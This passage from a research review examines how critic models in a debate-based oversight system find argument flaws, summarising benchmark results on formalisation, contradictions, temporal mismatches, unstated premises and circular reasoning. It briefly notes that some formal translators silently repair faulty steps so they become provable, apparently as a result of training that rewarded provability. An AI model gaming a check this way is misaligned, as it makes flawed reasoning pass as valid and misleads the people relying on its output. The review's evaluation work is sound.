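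In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call these two errors "error induction" and "silent correction" and measure them in mathematics. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked as error-free, then used a model to alter each step slightly so that it became invalid. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proved the translation of an altered step, the translator had repaired the error.

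One repair shows how hard these errors can be to notice. The altered step involved the equation 3ˣ = 5, which has a real solution but no whole-number solution. The translator Kimina treated x as a real number in the correct version and as a whole number in the faulty one. The whole-number reading made the premise impossible, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the faulty step became provable.

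All four specialised translators that Cornish and colleagues tested often repaired errors in this way. Goedel handled correct steps best but was also the most prone to repairing faulty ones, probably because its training rewarded provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, repaired errors much less often. This is encouraging for R-Debater, which uses general-purpose models. However, the test cannot detect a translation that changes the meaning of a step without changing whether it is valid, so the true error rates are higher. It also covers only mathematics, where wording is far more exact than in a debate.

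For ordinary arguments, the best evidence comes from an engine called AAR. A model writes out an argument's premises and conclusion and translates them into logic, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows. A model then translates the logic back into English and judges whether the result matches the original. If either check fails, the engine tries again. *ReviewScore* (2025) applied AAR to criticisms in peer reviews of AI papers. All the reconstructions were valid, and human annotators rated their faithfulness at 4.5 out of 5 on average.

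The same engine, AAR, did much worse on general arguments. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, compared it with a new engine of their own, GAAR. AAR's reconstructions were still 100% valid, but a model judging faithfulness preferred them in only 21.4% of the comparisons that had a winner. AAR often turned inductive arguments into deductive ones. Ryu and colleagues also found premises that had become too general, as when "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" becomes "All medicines reduce cold symptoms". A critic would correctly find an overgeneralisation in that reconstruction, but the speaker never made it.

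A perfect validity score should therefore worry anyone looking for flaws. Many real arguments are not deductively valid, so an engine that makes them all valid must be changing some of them. GAAR handles inductive arguments by adding a premise of the form "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." This is an accepted technique in informal logic, but it moves any weakness in the step from premises to conclusion into the new premise, where a critic that checks only the steps will not find it.

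In the same comparison, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, with an ordinary prompt and no engine, produced valid reconstructions 80.8% of the time. It nearly tied with GAAR on faithfulness, winning 48.8% of the decided comparisons, which suggests that GAAR's extra components improved validity but did little for faithfulness.

GAAR looks for fallacies before it reconstructs the argument, because a fallacious argument needs a different reconstruction from a sound one. R-Debater reconstructs first, so its chain writer has to connect the claims before any check of whether they fit together. But it is hard to identify a fallacy before working out what the argument is, so Ryu and colleagues let GAAR's engine revise its verdict about fallacies if the reconstruction keeps failing.

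Unstated premises pose another problem. About 41% of the premises in the 3,175 arguments that GAAR reconstructed were implicit, so the engine had to supply them. Each one is a guess about what the speaker had in mind, and adding it may repair a bad argument. R-Debater's chain writer may use only the given predicates, which should keep it from inventing premises. But this leaves the gaps open, and since the critic is instructed to report missing links, it may find fault with a good argument.

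### How well models translate arguments

A translation can be well formed and still be wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested systems that translate mathematical statements into Lean, including its own agent. Of the agent's translations, the Lean software accepted 87.2%, and 57.7% were both accepted and faithful to the original meaning. Across eight systems, the gap between these two measures ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. Showing the agent Lean's error messages raised both figures, but nearly half of the additional translations that Lean accepted did not keep the original meaning. R-Debater has no software like Lean to reject even a badly formed predicate.

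R-Debater's translator also has to create its own predicate names, such as NearlyHalts and BelowBaseline. *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) found that giving models the correct predicate names greatly improved their translations. Having models work out the names in a separate first step did not work well.

Newer models seem to translate better. In *Beyond Compilation*, GPT-5.2 graded translations by two models released after it and rejected 54 of them, but a review attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors, which suggests that the grader was unreliable. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* found similar problems with Claude Opus 4.5 as the grader. A hand check of 50 cases showed that it had marked some logically equivalent translations as errors and had missed real errors in 6 cases. Having a model check each reconstruction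 will catch some mistakes but also add false alarms.

### Reconstructing in one step or several

Reconstruction has advantages besides bringing scattered claims together. In SymbCoT, Xu and colleagues attribute 6.3 percentage points of GPT-4's average accuracy on logic problems to translating them into symbols.

Learning to reconstruct arguments also seems to make models better at assessing them. Ryu and colleagues trained small models on GAAR's reconstructions before training them on seven tests of critical thinking. For an eight-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on a legal reasoning test from 54.7 to 62.9, while training on unstructured analyses of the same arguments raised it only to 56.4. The gain on a logical reasoning test was much smaller, from 84.5 to 85.4. But the trained models read the original arguments during the tests, whereas R-Debater's critic reads a reconstruction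 instead. Ryu and colleagues also left fallacious arguments, the kind a critic most needs to understand, out of the training data because including them made the results worse.

Removing filler is a weaker reason to reconstruct an argument than it seems. The globalisation chain is only about a third shorter than the speeches, and a current model can read a full debate in one go. In R-Debater's dataset, a full debate has two long speeches in each round and is about 30,000 Chinese characters long.

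Ozaki and colleagues made the most direct comparison of one-step and multi-step prompting, using counter-arguments on 100 debate topics. In their fullest pipeline, a model listed an argument's stated and unstated premises, chose one to attack, ideally one that the argument relied on heavily but defended poorly, and then wrote the counter-argument. The one-step version put all these instructions into a single prompt and asked for only the finished counter-argument, so the model never wrote out the premises.

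The one-step version produced the stronger counter-argument in 65% of direct comparisons. In a simpler pair of methods, where the model chose from a list of stated premises, the one-step version won 56% of the time with the same criteria and 49% without them, effectively a tie. Ozaki and colleagues say that one-step methods "consistently" did better, which is true of their other measures but not quite of overall strength.

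They also tried a prompt that asked for a counter-argument without mentioning premises. It beat all three pipelines, although the fullest one came close. But it lost to the fullest one-step prompt, which ranked near the top in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for the simple prompt. So telling the model to think about premises seems to help, but making it write them out in a separate step seems to hurt. One likely reason is that a bad choice of premise in an early step commits the model to a weak attack. In earlier work by the same group, experts agreed with only 79% of the premises that GPT-4 picked as good targets. Models also sometimes attacked premises that the original argument didn't imply.

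These results need some caution because GPT-4o did most of the judging, and its rankings agreed only weakly with those of human debate experts (about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). The experts also agreed only weakly with each other (0.30 to 0.36). The models that wrote the counter-arguments date from 2024, and newer ones may lose less between steps.

Still, the results fit what happened in the globalisation example, where information about China disappeared between steps. They don't show that reconstruction is useless, since a critic can rebuild an argument with the original in front of it. The simplest change to R-Debater would be to give the critic both the speeches and the chain, as Xu and colleagues did with their sentences and symbols. The critic could then use the chain to follow the argument and check it against the speeches for errors.

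## Contradictions and temporal mismatches

A contradiction is a set of claims that cannot all be true in the same sense and at the same time. Of the flaws on R-Debater's list, it best fits the ban on new evidence, because a critic can show that the opponent has said something false without knowing anything about the subject. If a speaker says that a factory closed for good in May and that it was running in June, at least one of the claims is false, though the critic can't tell which. If the conclusion needs only one of them, the speaker may be able to withdraw the other without weakening the argument, so the judge also has to know which claim the conclusion needs.

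The words "in the same sense" rule out many apparent contradictions. A country's exports can rise in value and fall in volume in the same year if prices go up. A medicine can be safe for adults and unsafe for infants.

### Claims that only seem to contradict each other

| | Example | Why it is not a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | "We will provide extensive social benefits." "We will lower all taxes." | The government could borrow the money |
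| Concession | "Remote work slows down training, but it saves firms money overall." | The speaker admits a cost and says that something outweighs it |
| Supposition | "Suppose the ban works. Then smuggling should have stopped, and it hasn't." | The speaker never claims that the ban works |
| Change of position | "Abolish the tax." Two speeches later: "Halve the tax." | The speaker may have given up the earlier claim |
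| Conflict with outside facts | "The Channel Tunnel opened in 1890." | The claim is false, but it conflicts with nothing else the speaker said |

The example of tension, promising both benefits and tax cuts, comes from *Misleading through Inconsistency* (Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber, 2025), which collects pairs of political statements. The paper reserves "surface contradiction" for pairs that are incompatible from the wording alone. It classes benefits and tax cuts as a "factual inconsistency" because seeing the problem takes some knowledge of public finance, and the two promises don't exclude each other. A weaker category covers statements that favour opposing values, such as supporting data privacy while developing precisely targeted advertising. A critic can reasonably report any of these, but it should not present a tension as a contradiction. A speaker can answer the tension between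 benefits and tax cuts by explaining where the money will come from, but has to withdraw one of the claims to resolve a real contradiction.

A model can easily lose a supposition when it reconstructs an argument as a reasoning chain. An argument that assumes the other side's view in order to refute it should end in a contradiction. If the model drops the word "suppose", the opponent seems to claim both that the ban works and that it doesn't. Concessions carry a similar risk, and in the globalisation example the chain included one that the opponent never made.

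A change of position is harder to classify. Sagimbayeva and colleagues mention the German Greens, who had rejected arms deliveries to war zones but supported them for Ukraine after Russia's invasion in 2022. Voters may want an explanation, but a party that changes its mind when circumstances change hasn't contradicted itself. To avoid such cases, the annotators had to assume that the same person made both statements on the same day. A critic in a debate can't assume this, because the speeches are given in turn, so it has to check whether the speaker openly withdrew the earlier claim. If so, there is no contradiction, although the judge should then ask whether the conclusion still has enough support. A speaker who keeps using both versions, each where it is convenient, is contradicting themselves.

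The line between contradictions and conflicts with outside facts is not perfectly sharp. "Ana was in Paris at noon" and "Ana was in Tokyo at noon" conflict only because nobody can be in two places at once, which the speaker didn't say. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025), a paper on plot holes, therefore counts a statement as an error if the rest of the story, together with what readers ordinarily believe, implies that it is false. A similar rule would work for a critic, which could use common knowledge to show that two claims conflict, provided the opponent made both.

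### Contradictions that need three claims

Suppose a speaker makes three claims about a yes-or-no vote in which nobody abstained: Ana and Ben voted differently, Ben and Carla voted differently, and Carla and Ana voted differently. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three, because at least two of the three people must have voted the same way. A critic that compares claims only two at a time will miss this contradiction.

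Let c₁ to cₙ be the claims and w a possible situation. Checking pairs establishes only that

∀i,j ∃w (cᵢ and cⱼ are both true in w),

where each pair may need a different situation. For the claims to be consistent, a single situation has to fit them all:

∃w ∀i (cᵢ is true in w).

The vote is a plain-language version of an example in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), which also proves that such sets exist at larger sizes. For example, if eleven delegates have ten hotel rooms between them, and a speaker claims for each of the 55 pairs of delegates that the two have different rooms, the claims can't all be true. But if the speaker takes back any one claim, the other 54 can all be true.

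Speakers in a debate apply general rules to particular cases, and three claims are enough to produce a contradiction when they do. An example is "trade recovers wherever a government controls the outbreak", "this government controlled the outbreak" and "its trade has not recovered". Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. The speaker might make each claim in a different speech.

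Checking larger groups one by one soon becomes impractical. Thirty claims form 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and more than a billion groups of all sizes. He and colleagues instead ask a model whether the whole set is consistent. If it isn't, their program splits the set in half and tests each half. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from both, so the program keeps one half fixed while trimming the other, then trims the first. It stops when removing any remaining claim would end the conflict. With a perfectly reliable model, the number of questions needed to find a conflict among k of N claims grows roughly as k log N.

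A flaw report should cite exactly such a group. If it cited only two of the three claims about the vote, a judge would find those two compatible and dismiss a correct report as a false alarm.

### Three kinds of temporal mismatch

At least three different mistakes fit the name "temporal mismatch".

One kind of temporal mismatch is using evidence from one period to support a claim about another. A speaker might cite a 2018 survey of office workers to show what office workers want today. This is a flaw if something relevant has probably changed in between, as attitudes to remote work did after 2020. Age alone doesn't make evidence unsuitable, since a 1950 measurement of the speed of sound is still good. The critic can see the gap between the dates in the argument itself, but often needs outside knowledge to say why it matters. A speaker can also wrongly apply later evidence to an earlier period,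 such as by using figures published in 2025 to argue that a minister should have known better in 2020.

Another mistake is to put a cause after its effect, as in "The tax cut in June produced the hiring boom that spring." Causes don't come after their effects, so this is a contradiction and the easiest kind of temporal mismatch to prove. But firms may have hired in the spring because they expected the tax cut, in which case the announcement was the cause and the speaker described it loosely. A fair report would say that the dates rule out the cut itself as the cause and that the speaker hasn't mentioned any earlier announcement.

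The last is to read a short shock as a trend, for instance by inferring from one terrible quarter that world trade is in long-term decline. R-Debater's critic made this objection in the globalisation example. The error overlaps with overgeneralisation, because the speaker generalises from one stretch of time to a longer one. Some shocks do have permanent effects, as when a shipyard closes in a recession and never reopens, so the critic should check whether the speaker has given any reason to expect the change to last beyond a single figure from the middle of the shock.

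### How dates change the verdict

Suppose an opponent says in one speech, "Exports are below their 2019 level," and in another, "Exports are above their 2019 level." Without dates, the two statements contradict each other. If the first describes 2020 and the second describes 2023, after a recovery, both can be true.

Dates can also expose a conflict between claims that seem compatible, such as "Exports stayed below their 2019 level until the recovery" and "Exports passed their 2019 level before the election." If the speaker has said elsewhere that the recovery began in autumn 2022 and the election was in spring 2022, exports passed the 2019 level before spring and also stayed below it until autumn, which is impossible. The contradiction involves four claims, two of which only give dates and look like background.

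A reconstruction that leaves out dates can cause both false alarms and missed flaws. R-Debater's first prompt does ask for temporal relations, but it would help to label every claim in the chain with the period it is about and the speech in which the opponent made it. Knowing the speech would show the critic where the opponent might have changed position. If the opponent gave no date, the claim should be marked as undated, because a critic that fills in a date from memory is adding evidence.

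### How well models find contradictions in long texts

ContraDoc, a dataset that Li, Raheja and Kumar published in 2024, contains 449 documents with one contradictory sentence each and 442 with none. The average document has about 37 sentences. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to compare four prompting methods on GPT-4o and a weaker Llama model. No method was clearly best at deciding whether a document contained a contradiction. When the Llama model was asked to criticise its own answers, it missed far more contradictions than with the other methods but raised fewer false alarms.

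One method did stand out at identifying the right sentence. It deletes the sentences the model has flagged, asks again about what remains, and repeats this until the model finds nothing more. A last step then reviews all the flagged sentences. In the version Tan and colleagues prefer, this step must keep at least one of them, which is a poor rule for a critic that reports to a judge because the model can't withdraw all its flags even when they are all false alarms.

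A judge needs a critic that can both detect that a document contradicts itself and identify where, and these are separate skills. If a critic flags 80% of contradictory documents and points to the right sentence in 70% of those, only 56% of the documents get a usable report. ContraDoc scores the second skill leniently, giving a model full marks for identifying the one altered sentence even if it doesn't identify what that sentence conflicts with.

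Ahuja and colleagues required both sides of the conflict. They took a fact from the opening of a short story, had a model rewrite the story as if that fact were false, and joined the rewritten later parts to the original opening. Human readers checked the results. The test has 207 stories with a planted plot hole and 207 without, averaging 731 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged whether a story had a plot hole 76% of the time, the same as nine English undergraduates. On a second set of stories averaging 2,703 words, the best model, o1, was right 61% of the time, where guessing gives about 50%. When it also had to locate the error, it scored 0.53, while always answering "no error" would have scored 0.51. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better, but even the longer stories are much shorter than a full debate.

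Ahuja and colleagues also tried a small model that compared every pair of sentences in a story. It scored only 0.04 on detecting and locating errors in the shorter stories, mostly because sentences that fit together in context can look contradictory without it. Pairwise checking misses conflicts among three claims, and it also reports conflicts that the surrounding text resolves.

Their work on summaries bears directly on reconstruction. Using their best detector, they found apparent plot holes in 31% of the original fairy tales and in 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, which had the lowest rate of any model they tried. Some of these are probably false alarms, but one example shows how a summary can create a contradiction. In the original, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon gives chase while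 asleep. A reasoning chain can lose a step in the same way.

For longer texts, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, built a checker on OpenAI's o4-mini that first collects suspicious passages and then compares them. In 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors, it found 55% of the errors, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional writers found only 17%. They earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 within two days, so they can't have read very carefully, but a hurried judge might do no better. A critic can therefore catch contradictions that people miss. The test included no stories without errors, so it doesn't give a false alarm rate. The paper also found that in stories written by models, contradictions about absolute time were, on average, almost 30% of the story's length away from the fact they contradicted. This supports bringing distant claims together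 before looking for conflicts.

More recent models can still be poor at finding contradictions. He and colleagues gave models about 28 factual claims, including two to six contradictory pairs, and asked for the largest consistent subset. Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept. When the program described above did the searching and used the same model only to check consistency, the figure rose to 97%. On another dataset, Opus 4.6 kept 98% without help, slightly more than with the program, so the benefit depends on the material. Every planted conflict in the first dataset was between two claims, so the results don't show how well models find contradictions that arise only from three claims together.

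The evidence is mixed on whether contradictions are harder to detect within one document or between documents. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) found that models had the most trouble with contradictions inside a single document, detecting between 0.6% and 45.6% of them depending on the model and prompt, and did better with contradictions between two documents. *LegalWiz* (2025), which planted contradictions in long legal documents, found that those between documents were harder. An opponent's speeches are somewhere between these two cases, so neither result transfers easily.

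Models also have to recognize "hard negatives", cases that resemble contradictions but aren't. In *TWIST* (2026), a test of systems that remember conversations, simple retrieval systems caught 76% to 97% of blatant contradictions but did worse on hard negatives. GPT-4o scored 0.57 on these with retrieval and 0.37 with the full context, while Claude and Gemini models scored 0.74 to 0.84 with retrieval. Ahuja and colleagues saw the same weakness in stories, where models mistook a character's bluff for an inconsistency. Models might also mistake a debater's supposition for a contradiction.

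The closest data to a debate are the 698 pairs of political statements that Sagimbayeva and colleagues collected. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.633 at telling inconsistent pairs from the rest, and individual annotators scored 0.617, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers estimated that the best possible score was about 0.786, because people disagree so much about what counts as inconsistent. The model's result is encouraging, but 484 of the pairs were inconsistent, a far higher share than in a real speech, and the model received the two statements side by side instead of having to find them.

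### How well models find errors of time

Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can work out a timeline. They wrote 360 short narratives and asked five models how each pair of events in a narrative related in time. The possible answers were the 13 relations in Allen's interval algebra, a 1983 system that covers every way two periods can be arranged, such as one coming before, overlapping or falling within the other.

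Many answers could not be scored because the models made formatting mistakes in the large tables they had to fill in. Among the rest, the best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering "before". It was right on about 91% of before-and-after pairs when the narrative, the list of events in the prompt, or both followed the true order. When both gave the later event first, as in a flashback, its accuracy fell to 74%. GPT-6-Luna showed a similar drop, to 71%. The models did much worse on partial overlaps, which none of them identified reliably. These were cheap models (the whole experiment cost about $9), so stronger ones would probably score higher.

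Debaters often state a result before explaining its cause, so the trouble with flashbacks is relevant to a critic looking for reversed causes. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) found a related problem, that models tended to treat whichever event a story mentioned first as the cause. When a model first drew a graph of causes and effects and then answered from the graph alone, stories told backwards caused no more trouble than stories told forwards. When the model could also see the story, it seemed to go back to relying on the order of events in the text. This supports R-Debater's design, in which the critic works from a reconstruction, and complicates the case for also showing the critic the original speeches. As a compromise, the critic could look for flaws in the reconstructed chain and then use the speeches only to check what it found.

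Sakhawat and colleagues also found that a consistent timeline can be wrong. DeepSeek contradicted itself only 0.3% of the time when given the same pair in reverse order, yet a quarter of its answers were incorrect. Most errors came from misreading the text, and very few from combining correct readings incorrectly.

Models do well when a question about time depends on familiar facts. In the simplest test in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1 spotted anachronisms involving American presidents with 95.0% to 99.8% accuracy. Most mistakes were near misses, such as denying that photography existed under Zachary Taylor, who took office in 1849. But in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), the slightly older Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 did little better than chance at deciding which of two historical events came first. Both tests measure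 what a model knows about history, whereas a critic under R-Debater's rules has to work from the dates in the argument.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models can spot evidence from the wrong period. It uses internet technical standards, which newer standards regularly replace. Each model received an answer that cited a standard as current on a certain date, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of that standard and its successor. It then had to say whether the citation was out of date. The controls used the same answer with a date before the successor existed, which made the citation correct. Four models passed nearly all of these controls, so they were comparing dates and not just objecting to old documents. In a pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters had flagged almost every old citation regardless of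 the date.

Shah and colleagues then added a record of which standards were still in force, with some replacements missing. In the 24 cases where the record was wrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 outdated citations from the texts alone but only 1 with the record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9 and the small Gemma 4 model from 13 to 0, even though the models still had the documents that exposed the error. A critic that receives both a reasoning chain and the original speeches might trust the chain in the same way. Warning the models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for all but Gemma. The warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

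No published test seems to measure how often critics find temporal mismatches in debate arguments, and no one appears to have tested, in any kind of text, whether they notice when a short shock is treated as a trend. The control that Shah and colleagues used would be easy to adapt. A researcher could take a speech that cites a 2018 survey on a subject where opinion is known to have shifted since, and prepare one version that draws a conclusion about 2018 and another that draws it about 2026. A good critic would object only to the 2026 version.

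## Unsupported assumptions, circular reasoning and overgeneralisation

Unsupported assumptions, circular reasoning and overgeneralisation are weaker findings than a contradiction, because they show only that a conclusion has less support than it seems. The opponent may be able to supply the missing support when asked.

These flaws are also harder to report fairly than contradictions, which are either present or not. Support for a claim comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends partly on what the audience already accepts.

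### Every argument has unstated premises

Someone who says, "The pharmacy closes at six, so we should leave now," is assuming that it is nearly six, that the journey takes some time, that they need something from the pharmacy and that it is open today. Few listeners would want all of this spelled out. In the arguments that Ryu and colleagues reconstructed, about two premises in five were implicit.

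A critic that looks for an unstated premise can always find one. If the stated premises don't guarantee the conclusion, the speaker is at least assuming that they make it likely. If the speaker says so, the critic can ask for a reason to believe it, and then for a reason to believe that reason. "This argument relies on an unstated assumption" is true of almost everything people say, so a judge learns nothing from it.

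A better test has two parts: an unstated premise is a flaw if it is load-bearing and this audience has reason to doubt it. To find out whether a premise is load-bearing, the critic can suppose that it is false and see what remains of the argument. If P stands for the stated premises and U for the unstated one, U is load-bearing when

P and U together support the conclusion, but P and not-U do not.

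Take the argument "Our town should close its library, because visits have fallen by half since 2015."

| Possible unstated premise | Load-bearing? | Doubtful? | Report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits are a good measure of how much people use the library | Yes | Yes, since people may borrow e-books from home | Yes |
| A library with half as many visits is no longer worth its cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
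| The council has the power to close the library | Yes | No | No |
| Libraries in other towns have lost visitors too | No | Yes | No |

The answers in the "Doubtful?" column depend on who is listening. Bond traders need no explanation of "Interest rates will rise, so bond prices will fall", but a jury might. In an oversight debate the audience is the judge, who usually knows less than the debaters. The judge may doubt a premise that every specialist accepts, in which case the flaw report is a request for an explanation. The judge may also accept a premise that specialists reject, such as that a herbal remedy must be safe because it is natural. A critic that went only by the judge's existing doubts would miss premises of this second kind, where the judge most needs help. "Doubtful" should therefore include premises that the judge would doubt after hearing what the critic knows. Under R-Debater's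 ban on new evidence, the critic could name such a premise but would have trouble explaining what is wrong with it.

The critic also has to infer which premise the speaker left out. Someone who says "She's a doctor, so she'll know whether the rash is serious" might be assuming that doctors can always tell, or only that they usually can. The argument needs only the weaker premise, so a critic that supplies the stronger one and refutes it hasn't refuted the argument.

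### Missing support in proofs and medical reasoning

An unsupported assumption is often a claim that the opponent states without giving a reason, while a missing link is a step that the opponent never states. The limited evidence suggests that models catch unsupported claims more easily than missing steps.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, applied something close to the two-part test to proofs. They define "premise smuggling" as asserting a non-trivial claim as background knowledge, without proof or citation. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier Google model, write eight proofs for three research-level questions. A program then searched the proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "fundamental result" and passed each sentence it found to a smaller model, which had to confirm that the claim was non-trivial, that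 the argument depended on it and that nothing nearby supported it.

In one proof, Gemini relied on the claim that the question was meant to test, calling it "a fundamental result". The claim was false, but the rest of the proof followed correctly from it. Checking the proof's citations would not have exposed the error, because Gemini cited nothing for the claim.

The smaller model confirmed five smuggled premises, and the researchers judged all five to be real. But these came from only four of the eight proofs, and the other four also contained smuggled premises. In those four, Gemini had mostly applied a genuine result where its conditions don't hold. The unstated premise is that the conditions do hold, and no particular wording signals it. The sample is tiny, and because all eight proofs had the flaw, the results provide little evidence of how often the method would wrongly flag a good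 proof.

Medicine offers more data on missing steps. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models insert 14 kinds of error into correct medical reasoning, and physicians reviewed the results. One kind of error deletes a step that the later reasoning depends on. The team then trained a small model to mark every step as correct or faulty. On new examples, it caught 97.5% of the steps with altered quantities but only 53.4% of those labelled as missing a prerequisite. Including examples of missing prerequisites in the training data raised their detection rate by about 7 percentage points, but the share of error-free reasoning chains that received a false alarm also rose by 1.3 points.

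The gap is understandable because an altered number is on the page for the model to check, whereas the model can detect a deleted step only by inferring what should have been there.

Models do much better when they can choose from a list. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) brings together 46 tests from earlier research that measure skill with arguments. In one of them, the model reads a reason, a claim and two candidate premises, and picks the premise that explains why the claim follows. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, scored 0.908 out of 1 after seeing a few examples. Models can apparently recognise the right missing premise when they are shown it, but a critic has to notice the gap unaided and then decide whether it matters.

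### Argumentation schemes and critical questions

Argumentation schemes can help a critic decide which unstated premises to ask about. The philosopher Douglas Walton and two co-authors catalogued them in a 2008 book. Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, quote its definition of schemes as "stereotypical patterns of inference that capture common types of defeasible arguments". A defeasible argument gives a reason to accept its conclusion, but further information could defeat it. The scheme for expert opinion runs roughly as follows:

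- E is an expert in subject S.
- E says that A is true, and A belongs to subject S.
- So A is plausibly true.

Each scheme comes with critical questions. For this one, they include how good an expert E is, whether A falls within E's subject, what exactly E said, whether E is impartial, whether other experts agree and what evidence E has. Most of these questions correspond to a premise that speakers rarely state, such as that the expert has no reason to mislead anyone. A critic that recognises the scheme can therefore check a short list of likely assumptions instead of trying to find every assumption behind the argument.

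A critical question may have a good answer, so raising one does not establish a flaw. A critic that reported every question as a flaw would produce half a dozen reports whenever an opponent mentioned an expert. Some questions also require a reason to ask them. The critic can always ask what the expert said, because anyone who cites an expert should be able to answer. But asking "Is she biased?" is only an insinuation unless the critic has some reason to suspect bias.

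Questions suit a critic that isn't allowed to add evidence. Kanadan, Kiesel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Webis at CQs-Gen 2025* that language models can't be relied on to produce factual counterarguments, but that a model needs no facts to ask about a hidden assumption. If the debate allows it, a judge could also put the question to the opponent and see whether they answer.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, proposed having models write critical questions for real debate speeches. Many of the questions their models produced weren't critical. Their follow-up paper, *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), describes a dataset of about 5,000 hand-labelled questions. In July 2025, thirteen teams competed on the task at the ArgMining workshop. Each system had to write three questions for each of 34 short debate speeches. A question counted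 as "useful" if it could challenge an argument in the speech, "unhelpful" if it was reasonable but unlikely to challenge anything, and "invalid" if it was irrelevant, too general or badly reasoned. A system's score was the percentage of its questions that were useful.

Favero and colleagues won with a score of 67.6, so even the winning system produced questions that were not useful about a third of the time. Kanadan and colleagues came fifth with 57, and Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2025, *TriLLaMA at CQs-Gen 2025*) came sixth with 55.9.

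All three teams generated more questions than they needed and then had a model choose the best, but the models chose poorly. In development tests, Favero and colleagues had one model write eight questions per speech and another pick three. The chosen questions were useful 59.3% of the time, compared with 55.9% for three picked at random. Perfect selection would have reached 93.5%, so the eight nearly always included good questions, but the model could hardly identify them.

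Turkstra and colleagues had the same problem. Their classifiers labelled 75% to 85% of the generated questions useful, when only 44.4% were. The comparison is imperfect because the lower figure covers only the 180 questions, out of 340, that went into at least one of the team's three submissions, and the graders could not evaluate 17.8% of those. Leaving these out raises the useful share to 54%, still far below what the classifiers reported. Turkstra and colleagues suspect that the models were checking whether a question was relevant to the speech, not whether it challenged the argument. A model asked to find flaws could easily make the same mistake and report objections that are on topic but don't weaken the argument.

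Two models also debated which questions were useful, with a third as judge. The debate scored 52.0, slightly worse than the 53.9 from asking one model directly. The debaters sometimes lost track of the exchange and ignored what their opponent had said, and they tried to discuss all ten questions at once. These were Llama models from 2024, so newer ones might handle the format better.

The evidence on including schemes in the prompt is mixed. In tests by Favero and colleagues, 57.7% of the chosen questions were useful without schemes and 56.5% with them. Choosing from a pool of questions from both kinds of prompt worked best, at 62.4%. Kanadan and colleagues dropped their scheme-based prompt because it produced rigid, templated questions, but in their own results it did no worse than an ordinary prompt with the same model (0.72 for both on the larger development set). Schemes seem most useful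 as an addition to a general prompt. R-Debater already has a component that labels schemes in the speeches it retrieves, so it would take little extra work to label the opponent's argument too and give the critic the matching questions.

The scores measure whether a question could challenge an argument, not whether the argument has a flaw. A speech with no serious weakness can still prompt three useful questions. The competition therefore gives some evidence of whether models can find the right point to question, but it doesn't measure how often they report flaws that aren't there.

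### When a circle is a flaw

A circular argument uses its own conclusion as a premise. It can be valid, since any claim follows from itself, and even sound. But it cannot persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion, because they have the same doubt about the premise.

Speakers rarely repeat a conclusion word for word. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), which classifies errors in proofs, therefore counts a proof as circular if it assumes the conclusion "or an equivalent reformulation", openly or not. Consider this argument:

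"The health service should fund this drug, because it is good value. It is good value because its benefits justify its cost. And the benefits clearly justify the cost, because this is just the kind of treatment that public money ought to pay for."

The claims are A (the service should fund the drug), B (it is good value), C (its benefits justify its cost) and D (public money ought to pay for it). An arrow points from each reason to the claim it supports.

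```
As the speaker words it:     D --> C --> B --> A

If D and A are one claim:    A --> C --> B
                             ^           |
                             |           |
                             +-----------+
```

The argument is circular because, for a drug that only public money would pay for, D and A are the same claim. The speaker's wording makes it look like a chain that starts from D. A program can quickly find loops in a graph, but it is harder to decide which sentences make the same claim. A model that merges only near-identical sentences will miss the loop in the drug argument, while one that merges claims too readily will create loops that aren't there, for example by treating "recorded crime has fallen" and "crime has fallen" as one claim.

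A loop is a serious flaw only if the conclusion has no support from outside the loop. If the speaker had cited a trial showing that the drug adds years of healthy life, C would have independent support, and the appeal to public money would simply add nothing. A critic can test for this by deleting the arrow that starts from the conclusion and checking what support remains. Here, only the speaker's confidence is left. A fair critic should also check whether the speaker said what "kind of treatment" this is, because a remark such as "it treats a fatal disease in children" would be a separate reason.

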